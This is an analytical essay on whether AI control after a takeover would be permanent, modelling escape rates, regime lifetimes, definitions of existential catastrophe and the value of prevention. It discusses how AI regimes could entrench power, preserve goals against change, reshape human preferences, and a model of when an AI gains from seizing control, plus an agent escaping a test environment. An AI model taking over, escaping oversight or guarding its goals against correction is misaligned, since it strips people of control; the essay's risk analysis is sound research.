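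How defence-dominance affects people under AI control depends on what they still hold. It would make it nearly impossible for them to retake a world they had lost completely. But a human settlement that had kept its own territory and weapons might be just as hard for the AI systems to remove.

The people might change too. MacAskill expects that rulers with advanced technology could choose the preferences of the beings they create, and probably those of human children as well. A population designed to approve of its rulers would not rebel and would need little surveillance. The chance that people regain control after a collapse could then be close to zero, even if billions of them were alive and free to act.

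AI control could also end without a collapse if the regime chose to hand control back. MacAskill notes that a dictator might later choose to give up power, and that many supposedly locked-in states last only because those in charge never change their minds. A voluntary handover by an AI is less likely if the argument from error correction holds, since a system that preserves its original goals will give up power only if doing so serves those goals.

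### What could still end an AI regime

Any fixed number of copies fails eventually. In the example above, even five copies of every bit would contain a lasting error after trillions of years. But the regime can add copies, and going from five to seven would lengthen the wait by a factor of about 30 billion. The chance of an error is therefore never exactly zero, but this objection gives no reason to expect one on any timescale that matters.

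The calculation also assumes, less plausibly, that copies fail independently. If a single cause had a one-in-a-million chance per year of corrupting every copy at once, the average time until all were corrupted would be at most a million years, however many copies there were. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need. A hack might do more damage in a world that ran everything on one kind of system than in a more decentralised one.

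Error correction protects stored goals, but it does not stop an AI system from learning things that change how it applies them. Humans seem to store their values in a mix of habits and intuitions, and if AI systems do the same, new experience could gradually change their values. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the regime consult freshly restored copies of the original system before any major decision. It could give several copies the evidence in different orders, let them argue, and take a majority vote. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more. To build a more capable successor, the regime could make each new system only slightly stronger than the ones testing it, and use many testers.

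A majority vote removes random drift, but it fails if every copy accepts the same mistaken argument. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, stop philosophical enquiry or even halt technological progress. They acknowledge that stopping technology too early might leave the regime stuck on Earth when the planet becomes uninhabitable. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. However, a ruling AI with ambitious goals might prefer some risk of drift to permanent stagnation.

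Drift would also not necessarily help people, because an AI regime whose goals had changed completely would still be an AI regime. Drift would help only if the new goals favoured people, or if parts of the regime drifted in different directions and began to fight each other.

Conflict between AI systems is perhaps the most plausible way for AI regimes to end often. The main argument of *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a single dominant institution, so it does not rule out such conflict. But the paper also suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would remove a common cause of war, the inability to make binding promises. MacAskill describes a similar treaty between countries, in which each could check that the other's military AI systems were built to obey it. Such checks would require a far better understanding of the inner workings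 of AI than anyone has today. Rival AI systems with that understanding could share the world without fighting, and people would lose any chance to regain control that a war might have given them.

Finnveden and colleagues concede that a more powerful alien civilisation could overthrow any regime on Earth. They cite models in which first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life, so alien intervention adds almost nothing to the escape rate over the next few million years. There is also no particular reason to think that aliens would put humans back in charge.

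The two quantities in the escape rate are therefore connected. A fragile AI regime might fall to a power cut or a conflict between its parts, which would leave most people unharmed. A regime with copies all over the planet would survive these, but many of the physical disasters large enough to destroy it would also kill everyone. So the better protected a regime is against accidents, the more likely it is that whatever ends it also ends humanity. The main exceptions are software failures, drift and a voluntary return of power, which could end even a well-protected regime without physical destruction.

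### How long human regimes have lasted

History provides data on how regimes end, although all the rulers were human. Samuel Arbesman analysed a data set compiled by Rein Taagepera, with approximate dates for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, and found that their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with a much larger database and again found an exponential distribution, with a typical lifetime of about 300 years. This corresponds to a constant risk of ending of about 0.33% per year, at which 28% of empires would end within their first century and 3.6% would last longer than a thousand years.

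An empire can change over its lifetime even if its risk of ending stays constant. Ciliberti also estimated the size of each empire over time and found that long-lived ones shrink during roughly the last fifth of their existence. An observer who tracked an empire's size might therefore be able to tell that its end was near, which would be impossible from its age alone.

Another survival study, summarised in an article published by Resilience, found in two databases that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. The article also mentions a study of historical crises in which the average state or empire lasted 201 years. Researchers disagree about whether the risk is constant, but none of these results resembles a closing window, in which a regime becomes steadily safer the longer it lasts. If the pressures that weakened older states also affected AI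 regimes, the rate at which those regimes ended would rise with age.

Individual rulers' reigns end much sooner. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, a talk on joint work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg, Haywood describes the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Reigns ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years, which implies an average reign of 14.4 years and a yearly risk of 6.9%.

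The same record shows that a system of rule can last much longer than any one ruler. The period covers about 2,130 years, long enough for nearly 150 average reigns. If we ignore gaps and rival claimants, imperial rule itself ended only once. Another emperor followed about 99% of reigns, and the yearly rate of leaving imperial rule was about 0.05%, compared with 6.9% for the end of a reign. One event is far too little to establish a rate, and the republic that followed soon broke up among warlords. But a model that treated the end of each reign as the end of imperial rule would have overestimated the yearly rate of leaving it by a factor of about 150.

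The studies of empires and states measure when a regime ended, but they too omit whether the people it had ruled took power afterwards. They can therefore inform the first quantity in the escape rate but not the second.

### Would rulers that do not age last longer?

Historical figures may overstate an AI ruler's risk of losing power, because an AI would not die of old age. The size of the overstatement depends on how many regimes ended because their leaders grew old. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Adding four years to the average Chinese reign, for example, would reduce the yearly risk from 6.9% to 5.4%. The constant rate at which reigns ended is consistent with a small effect, since a risk driven mainly by ageing would have risen with time on the throne.

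Finnveden and colleagues also report an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan, in work on the risk of totalitarianism, that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. This is compatible with Sandberg's figure, which is about how long a dictator stays in office, because a new leader can change policy while the same party remains in power. Removing old age might therefore preserve a regime's ideology for much longer without doing much to prevent its overthrow.

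Besides age, Caplan attributes Soviet decline to party members losing faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. If a single AI regime ruled the whole world, there would be no freer countries to compare it with, and the regime would not depend on the faith of human officials.

Ageing is only one of the causes that AGI would have to remove, and the near-zero estimate requires removing almost all of them. If AGI eliminated 90% of the historical risk to empires, an average AI regime would last 3,000 years. To reach a risk of one in ten million per year, it would have to eliminate 99.997%. Any cause that persisted even weakly would then account for nearly all the remaining risk. Finnveden and colleagues show how AGI could deal with each cause on their list, but they acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive.

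MacAskill replies to such appeals to history by comparing it to roulette, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. Past instability would be a poor guide to the future if its causes were about to disappear. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but it doesn't establish that historical instability will do so.

The historical figures could instead understate how often AI regimes would change. Finnveden and colleagues note that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and technological progress, both of which would run faster if the participants thought faster. If AI systems lived through political events a thousand times as fast as people do, the 300 years of an average empire would pass in less than four months. AI regimes might then replace one another several times a year until one became stable. People would probably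 have little part in these changes, because they would still think at their usual speed.

A rapid succession of AI regimes might end with one that is permanent. Finnveden and colleagues expect any society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state to enter one eventually. Suppose that after each collapse there is a 1% chance that people regain control, a 5% chance that the next AI regime is permanent, and a 94% chance that the next AI regime also collapses. People would then have a one in six chance of ever regaining control, however quickly the regimes collapsed.

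The next table gives the mean escape time for each pair of values of the two quantities. The first row uses the historical rate for empires, and the second uses the rate at which a regime has a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

| Rate at which AI regimes end | People return in 50% of cases | People return in 1% of cases | People return in 0.01% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 per year | 600 years | 30,000 years | 3 million years |
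| 1 in 10 million per year | 20 million years | 1 billion years | 100 billion years |

The evidence does not exclude any of these six figures. It gives some reason to expect an AI regime to collapse at a lower rate than an empire, provided that the regime is unified and has solved its own alignment problem. There are no data on the chance that people return, so the columns of the table cover a range of guesses.

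### Retaking control soon after a takeover

Research on emergency response concerns an earlier stage, when people still have weapons, networks and institutions of their own. Stix and colleagues grade a loss of control by its severity and by its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their "bounded" category covers cases that are hard but not impossible to contain. These cases belong to the contested phase that can follow a takeover, so they can provide evidence about the early rate of recovery but not about μ once AI control is entrenched.

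*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways a government could respond to a hostile AI that had already spread across the world's computers. The government could explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics over a wide area, shut down the global internet, or release a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue system. In principle, one country acting alone could do any of these quickly.

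All three options might fail, and they could badly harm the people they are meant to save. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also hit power grids and hospitals. Cutting off the internet might isolate the copies of a rogue AI without deleting them, and an AI built to hunt another AI would have to be powerful and trustworthy. Each option also depends on something people would have lost under entrenched AI control, whether nuclear weapons, authority over networks or an AI system that still obeyed them.

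*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, warns that containment may not work once an AI system controls significant resources. Its recommendations include measures to take well before that point, such as protecting the files that contain an AI model and designing systems to be secure from the start. The warning is consistent with the idea of a window that closes as the AI gains resources, but it is a judgement about what would happen, not a measurement.

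People might also lose time working out what was happening. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as one of the main needs, because the answer would shape the international response. In the earlier example of a contested phase, people had a 40% chance of retaking control before the AI systems became entrenched. That chance would fall to 34% if they did nothing for the first six months because they were still identifying their opponent, and to 22% if they did nothing for two years.

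The contained incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about entrenched AI control because people still held power over the systems involved and everything else. In one that EY describes, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and acted on its own across the internet.

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) tries to quantify the chance and consequences of losing control. It uses a bowtie diagram, with loss of human control in the middle, possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. The causes include deceptive AI systems and malicious misuse, and the consequences range from broken supply chains to a world locked into non-human values. The diagram also includes barriers, which can prevent the loss of control if they are on the left or limit the harm if they are on the right.

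Experts estimated the chance that each barrier fails. Across 1,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, the median chance of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The paper gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, "conditional on the top event", with an interval from 1.75 to 1.96. It concludes that mitigation would be effective in most scenarios.

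The published numbers suggest that this severity may not be conditional at all. It can't be a simple product of the chance of losing control and the severity of doing so, because 1.85 divided by 0.128 is 14.5, which is off the scale. But suppose that worlds in which people keep control count as 1, the lowest score, and worlds in which they lose it score s. The average over all worlds is then

1 + 0.128 × (s − 1),

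which equals 1.85 if s is about 7.6. With s fixed at that value, replacing 12.8% with the two ends of its interval gives average severities of 1.75 and 1.96. These are exactly the ends of the published interval for severity.

A severity score that was conditional on losing control would have no obvious reason to vary with the chance of losing it, though the match could be a coincidence. If the calculation did include that chance, a loss of control would score about 7.6 out of 10, and the conclusion that mitigation usually works would not follow.

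The failure rates that the experts assigned to the barriers determine the severity, so a low value mostly reflects their expectation that the barriers would hold. Even if 1.85 is the right conditional figure, it is not evidence that people could recover.

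## When does a loss of control count as permanent?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", defined it in 2013 as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe locks people into a bad set of futures, which could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Control by AI could be such a dystopia if life under it were bad enough.

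A literally permanent loss of control is an absorbing state, with an escape rate μ of exactly zero. Ord also includes cases with a remote chance of recovery. He expects every dystopia to end eventually, but thinks it would be much more likely to end in extinction or collapse than in a good future. Other writers call a loss permanent because escape would take longer than the period they are discussing, or because escape is possible but would require too great a sacrifice. The same takeover can therefore count as permanent under some of these definitions but not others.

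### A regime with a slight chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, test Bostrom's definition on two imaginary regimes. In one, a totalitarian government takes over the world, and mass surveillance makes escape impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Bostrom's definition correctly dates the catastrophe to the takeover. Most of the damage was done then, because from that point on something was eventually going to kill everyone.

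In the other case, there is "only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape". Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say no, because people have the same reasons to avoid such a regime as to avoid other existential catastrophes. But if we say yes and people then escape and recover, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe would depend on a rebellion that might come centuries later.

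In the models above, the chance of *ever* escaping is small only if the escape rate falls quickly or the regime can also end in another way. For example, the chance is 1% if the escape rate starts at 0.0002 per year and shrinks by about 2% a year. It is also 1% if the escape rate is constant but extinction is 99 times as likely as escape in any year.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the future is worth 100 under human control and nothing under AI control, and escaping would restore the full 100. If the chance of escape is 1%, the takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 1. It therefore counts as an existential catastrophe even if humans later escape.

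If people do escape, the expected value rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. If the regime instead closes the last way out, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. This loses only one point, compared with the 99 lost in the takeover, but they count it as another existential catastrophe because their definition depends on the fraction of remaining expected value lost.

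### Does "potential" require that no exit exists?

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines what "potential" could mean in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. One reading is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would destroy almost no potential, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might destroy none, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. If permanence means that no exit exists, perhaps nothing is permanent. The models above set the exit rate from extinction to zero because such possibilities are negligible, though not proven impossible.

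Another reading of "potential" is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this reading because many scenarios are worrying precisely when people would not act that well. She concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, which makes definitions based on potential equivalent to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

Greaves measures the loss against what immediate, painless extinction would destroy, and suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. We can apply these thresholds to the chain that includes extinction and secure human control (S). Suppose that nearly all the value of the future depends on reaching S. A world under human control has some chance P of getting there. After a takeover the chance is rP, where r = μ/(μ+δ) is the chance that AI control ends in escape rather than extinction. The takeover therefore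 destroys this fraction of the expected value:

(P − rP)/P = 1 − r = δ/(μ+δ).

At the 50% threshold, a takeover is an existential catastrophe if extinction is more likely than escape in any given year. At the 90% threshold, extinction has to be more than nine times as likely as escape. The average length of AI control doesn't matter, and neither do humanity's prospects before the takeover (P), which cancel out.

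This calculation gives no value to the years spent under AI control. But Greaves points out that replacing humans with another intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even AI systems without feelings might create large numbers of beings with good lives. If the future under AI control were worth 60% as much as under human control, a permanent loss of control would reduce the future's value by 40%, which is below both thresholds. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper published by Forethought, also separates permanence from catastrophe, arguing that events other than existential catastrophes can have effects that persist on astronomical timescales.

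### Losing the way out, or learning that there was none

Expected value depends on probabilities, so a definition based on it also has to specify whose probabilities count. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and people organise a resistance, hoping to win within their lifetimes. But advanced AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. If the resistance found out, its estimate of the future's value would fall sharply. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery would only be evidence of it.

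Suppose the resistance had put the chance that the regime was permanent at 20% before discovering proof that it was. Conditioning, the ordinary way of updating on evidence, would raise this probability to nearly 100%, so a definition based on conditioning would treat the discovery itself as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers what the discovery would cause rather than what it would indicate. Finding proof of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent, so under imaging the probability stays at 20% and the discovery destroys no value.

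The alternative, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, is to use objective chances. A fair coin, for example, has a 50% chance of landing heads whatever anyone believes. On this view, the regime's chance of falling was already close to zero before the discovery, so the discovery did not lower it. Greaves finds this approach plausible but harder to make precise, because it isn't clear whether the chances should come from psychology, social science or some other level of description.

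A century without an escape lowers people's estimate of a constant but unknown escape rate, but their actual chance of escape falls only if the rate itself falls. In the earlier example of a closing window, the chance of ever escaping is 39% at the takeover and 6.5% after a century without an escape. If escape would restore everything, the takeover destroys 61% of the expected value, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. The following century removes 83% of the remaining expected value.

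No particular event marks this further loss. Greaves notes that it is natural not to count the mere failure of something to happen as an event. By that standard, most of the remaining hope could disappear without a second existential catastrophe. Yet if the regime caused the same loss in a single day, it would count as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold.

A population born under AI control raises a related problem. Its evidence already includes the takeover, so relative to that evidence the takeover no longer reduces the expected value. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the probabilities that applied just before it happened.

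### How writers on AI use "permanent" and "irreversible"

Stix and colleagues based their classification of loss of control on 12 scenarios from a review of 130 works. It has three bands. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm but not enough to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control is hard but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and it results in human extinction.

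Tying permanence to extinction makes it unclear how to classify an AI regime that rules billions of living people. If its escape rate were 0.0001 per year, the regime would presumably count as bounded, as would an incident that engineers contain within a month. If the rate were zero, the regime would fit neither band, because nobody could contain it but humanity would survive. Stix and colleagues describe the bands as approximate and intend them to help policymakers tell minor failures from national emergencies. The bands work well enough for that, but not for describing how long AI control would last.

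Uuk and colleagues treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. They focus on AI systems that seek power because these would have the "most severe and irreversible consequences", reasoning that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. Their argument supports a lower escape rate for power-seeking systems, but not a rate of zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the word much more strictly. They point out that a low estimated chance of recovery expresses uncertainty about what will happen and doesn't show that an irreversible loss has occurred. Their symbol for irreversibility, I, stands for the probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and they warn against mistaking it for a physical measure. If a study measures failure to recover by some date T, they want it to report exactly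 that. A claim that the loss is irreversible also needs an explanation of why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable.

Three hundred years of AI control would show that escape had not been easy. Showing that it was impossible would require evidence about the regime itself, such as whether it depended on equipment that people could still reach. Even the engineering arguments in *AGI and Lock-in* more directly support a very low rate of regimes ending than a rate of exactly zero.

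### When escape costs too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control to include cases where recovery is "extremely costly". A summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, says only that regaining control can be "expensive or even impossible". Neither phrase specifies how high the cost would have to be or who would have to bear it.

Under one possible economic test, a loss of control is irreversible if rebuilding the institutions that people need to govern without AI would cost more than the benefits are worth. Suppose rebuilding would cost 50 times the institutions' yearly benefit, and the benefit would last forever. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the benefit is worth about 33 times its yearly amount, so rebuilding doesn't pay. At 1%, it is worth 100 times its yearly amount, so rebuilding does pay. Whether a loss counts as irreversible under this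 test can therefore depend on the discount rate alone.

An economic point of no return can also pass unnoticed. Suppose rebuilding initially costs 20 times its yearly benefit, and the cost grows by 3% a year as experienced people retire and records go missing. At the 3% discount rate, rebuilding stops being worthwhile after about 17 years. Cheaper technology could later make it worthwhile again, so whether rebuilding is affordable can change in either direction. These figures, like the escape rates, are illustrative.

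People might have a way to end AI control, such as the electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considers as a weapon against a rogue AI, but refuse to use it because too many of them would die. The escape rate would then depend on whether they ever changed their minds, so it can't be estimated from the expected number of deaths alone.

### One escape rate over different periods

Suppose that AI control has just begun, the escape rate μ is 0.0001 per year, people never lose control again after escaping, and nobody dies out. The expected number of years under AI control during the next T years is

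(1 − e^(−μT))/μ.

| Period | Chance of escape within it | Expected years under AI control | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.0% | 99.5 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 952 | 95% |
| 10,000 years | 63% | 6,321 | 63% |
| 100,000 years | over 99.99% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 years | practically 100% | 10,000 | 1% |

AI control fills about 952 of the next 1,000 years but only 1% of the next million. Someone planning for the next few generations could reasonably call it permanent, even though it could reasonably be called brief over a million years. If μ, the annual rate at which AI control ends, were one in ten million instead, AI control would also fill 95% of the next million years.

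The last column also gives the fraction of the future's value that the takeover destroys, assuming that people would otherwise have kept control throughout, that every year of human control is worth the same, and that years under AI control are worth nothing. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe if humanity's future is shorter than about 15,900 years at the 50% threshold, or about 2,100 years at the 90% threshold. As the future gets longer, the expected number of years lost rises, from 99.5 to 10,000 in the table, but the fraction falls, so a takeover with a larger expected loss can miss the threshold for an existential catastrophe when one with a smaller loss meets it.

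Greaves also considers a definition based on the value an event actually destroys, not on expected value. If humanity's future lasts 10,000 years, this takeover destroys more than half of its value only if AI control lasts more than 5,000 years, which has a 61% chance. At the 50% threshold, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by the expected-value definition from the day it happens. The actual-value definition counts it as one only in the 61% of histories where AI control lasts that long, and nobody can know in year 1,000 whether theirs is among them. Greaves regards this definition as reasonable too, because people can still try to reduce the risk of an event whose status they will learn only later.

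### What a claim of permanence should state

A claim that AI control would be permanent is easier to assess if it states a time horizon, the probability of escape within that horizon, and a definition of recovery. In the example above, the claim could be that people have a 9.5% chance of regaining the ability to correct or shut down the most powerful AI systems within 1,000 years. Two people who disagree about this claim can find out whether they disagree about the escape rate, the period or the meaning of recovery.

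The four senses of "permanent" then become different claims, and a single escape would affect each of them differently.

| Sense of "permanent" | What it means in the model | What one escape would show |
|---|---|---|
| No exit exists | The escape rate is always zero | The claim was false |
| Escape is very unlikely ever to happen | The escape rate falls quickly, or extinction is far more likely | Little, since unlikely events sometimes happen |
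| Escape takes longer than a stated period | The escape rate is small compared with one over the period | The claim was false for that regime, if the escape came within the period |
| Escape is unaffordable | The cost is more than people are willing to pay | Someone was able and willing to pay |

A definition of recovery must include a minimum duration for regained control. Suppose people can lose control again after an escape, at a rate of 0.01 per year, as in the two-state chain. If any return to human control counts as recovery, the mean wait is 10,000 years. If people must keep control for 1,000 years without a break, only about one escape in 22,000 qualifies, and the mean wait until such a period begins is about 222 million years. With the same rates, recovery within a million years is practically certain under the first definition and very unlikely under the second.

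Modelers should also state whether the probability is conditional on a takeover having happened. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that successful prevention can make the remaining catastrophes look worse. Suppose 10 in 100 possible histories contain a takeover, and 4 of these 10 takeovers are permanent. A new safeguard then prevents 5 of the 6 reversible takeovers and 1 of the 4 permanent ones. The chance that a takeover is permanent, if one happens, rises from 40% to 75%, but the overall chance of a permanent takeover falls from 4% to 3%.

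### Regaining power after most of the value is lost

People might regain control only after most of the world's population has died. Suppose a takeover immediately cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, and it stays there for 300 years until people regain control. The population then grows by 1% a year until it reaches the maximum Earth can support. That maximum is still 8 billion in one version of the example, but only 800 million in another, where the AI systems have badly damaged the planet. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every year of life has the same value and that the population would have stayed at 8 billion without the takeover.

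| Measure of recovery | Earth can support 8 billion | Earth can support 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| People control the most powerful AI systems again | Year 300 | Year 300 |
| The population returns to 8 billion | About year 760 | Never |
| Share of value kept over 1,000 years | 34% | 6% |
| Share of value kept over a million years | 99.9% | 10% |

The loss of control is temporary in both versions and lasts equally long. In the damaged world, though, most of the value is lost forever, even after control returns. Someone who defined recovery as regaining control would still report full success in year 300. Claims about control and value therefore need separate probabilities, even when they concern the same takeover.

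Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate human survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and meaningful human influence over its future. Preserving one doesn't guarantee the others, and the chances of preserving each can't just be multiplied together, because the losses may share causes. If each has a 90% chance of being preserved through a catastrophe, the chance of preserving all three is about 73% when the losses are independent. It could be as low as 70% if no two losses ever happen together, or as high as 90% if all three always do.

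The 99.9% in the table also depends on a contested view of value, in which people born after year 300 make up for the 7.92 billion who died in the takeover. Greaves notes that it is much less clear what "person-affecting" views, which broadly judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, imply about extinction. On some of these views, later births would not compensate for the deaths at all, so the first version would not be a near-complete recovery however long the horizon.

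Greaves describes an even more extreme case, in which a brief harm outweighs the rest of the future. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in constant torture, more than the expected number who will live after 2200. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. By the expected-value definition this is an existential catastrophe, although people are free again within two centuries. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and suggests that adding a condition of permanence to the definition could exclude it.

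Whether such a condition excludes it depends on the date from which we count the loss. If we count from before the sadist acted, a large fraction of the future's value is permanently lost, but if we count from 2200 onwards, none is. The same is true of the undamaged Earth in the table, which loses 66% of the value of the first thousand years but from about year 760 onwards is as good as it would have been without the takeover. Anyone who claims that a loss of value is permanent therefore has to give a starting date as well as a horizon.

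## Which decisions depend on whether AI control is final?

Many decisions don't depend on whether AI control would be permanent. If people would soon lose control again after any escape, preventing a takeover is worth nearly the same whether AI control lasts 10,000 years or forever. An AI weighing a takeover would care about that difference only if it were very patient. The difference matters more to people dividing money between preventing a takeover and preparing to recover from one, because preparation is wasted if recovery is impossible. As before, the escape and takeover rates below are illustrations, not estimates.

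### The value of preventing a takeover

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how quickly the effects of a present-day action fade. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future, and a common objection is that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney concentrates on actions that aim to put the world into a better state and have it stay there. Such an action has lasting value only if the better state persists and the worse state would also have persisted. Preventing a disaster that would soon have reversed itself achieves much less.

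In the model, later events wipe out the action's effect at a combined rate r per year. Some of them put the world into the worse state whatever happened before, such as a war that destroys the civilisation the action had saved. Others put it into the better state, such as the evolution of another intelligent species after humans die out. Once any such event has happened, the original action no longer makes a difference. The value of the action is therefore

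change in probability × ∫ (value per year at time t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life with the money. Work to prevent human extinction would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10^(−14). This deliberately low figure assumes that all human labour in that time could cut the risk by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. The model counts only value that comes after the thousand years.

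If people stay on Earth, reducing extinction risk beats public health only if r is below about 0.000000012 per year. If they spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to 0.000135 per year, because the number of stars they have reached grows roughly with the cube of time and a long-lasting effect applies to an ever larger civilisation. The Earth-only threshold also depends on Tarsney's cautious inputs. It would rise to 0.006 per year if $1 million cut the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as today.

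Tarsney's model carries over to the chain with two states, human control (H) and AI control (A). Imagine two copies of the world, one starting in H and one in A, and let the same events happen to both. A takeover leaves both copies in A, and an escape leaves both in H. The copies differ only until the first event of either kind, so r is the takeover rate plus the escape rate, λ + μ, and starting in H is worth

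1/(λ+μ)

extra years of human control on average.

The table also applies Tarsney's figures to a $1 million grant for preventing an AI takeover. It assumes that the grant changes the probability of human control a thousand years from now by the same 2 × 10^(−14), and that years under AI control are worth nothing. The last two columns give this grant's value as a multiple of the public health grant's.

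| Takeover rate λ | Escape rate μ | Extra years of human control | Grant's value, Earth only | Grant's value, with space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 9,091 | 0.00011 | 2.3 |

At a takeover rate of 0.01, people who avoided one takeover would probably suffer another within a century or two, so it hardly matters how long AI control would last. At a takeover rate of 0.00001, the main limit on the value of avoiding a takeover is the escape rate, μ. That value can't exceed 1/μ years, here 10,000, however secure human control becomes, because people would have escaped by then on average. With space settlement, the grant's value falls with roughly the fourth power of r in this range, so an 11-fold rise in r cuts the value by a factor of nearly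 15,000.

The escape rate matters even if human control is not yet secure, as long as people might make it secure. Suppose λ is 0.01 per year and people reach secure human control (S) from H at the same rate. If AI control is permanent, starting in H rather than A gives people a 50% chance of reaching S, which adds about 500,000 years of human control over the next million. If μ is 0.0001 per year, people would eventually reach S from A as well, so starting in H adds only about 10,000 years.

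These figures assume that an escape restores everything. If the first takeover made all later human control a tenth less valuable, then at λ = 0.00001 and μ = 0.0001 preventing that takeover would be worth the equivalent of 18,200 years, twice the figure in the table. The value of prevention would therefore depend on the damage as well as the escape rate.

Tarsney suggests that reducing extinction risk may be worth more than reforming institutions or values, because others could more easily undo a reform or achieve it later. An AI takeover without extinction could resemble either case, depending on μ. AI control is nearly as lasting as extinction if μ is one in a billion, but if μ is 0.01, it is more like a bad constitution that people could later reform.

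### The AI's own choice

In Saklakov's model, a successful takeover is permanent. If the AI's discount factor γ is 0.99 per step and people would otherwise shut it down with probability p = 1% per step, the AI benefits from a takeover if it loses less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward by carrying it out.

To make AI control temporary, suppose that people overthrow the AI and shut it down for good with probability q per step after a takeover. The takeover now pays if its cost is less than

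γ/(1 − γ(1 − q)) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

This follows Saklakov's timing, in which the AI incurs the cost immediately and receives its next reward one step later. People can first try to overthrow the AI after that reward. Letting them act before it would lower the threshold only slightly, from 39.8 to 39.7 at q = 0.1%.

| AI's discount factor and shutdown risk | q = 0 | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
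|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, p = 10% | 3.74 | 3.73 | 3.66 | 2.99 |
| γ = 0.99, p = 1% | 48.75 | 47.78 | 39.83 | no incentive |
| γ = 0.9999, p = 1% | 9,900 | 4,901 | 810 | no incentive |

The AI in the last row is a hundred times as patient as the one above it, and a 0.01% chance of overthrow halves the reward it would give up for control. The same chance barely affects the other two. But no AI in this model, however patient, gains from a takeover if people are as likely to shut it down afterwards as before, because it would lose a step's reward and still face the same risk.

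A 1% risk per step is far higher than the escape rates in most of the earlier examples. If a step is a day, an escape rate of 0.0001 per year makes q about 0.00003%, which would have almost no effect on any of the three.

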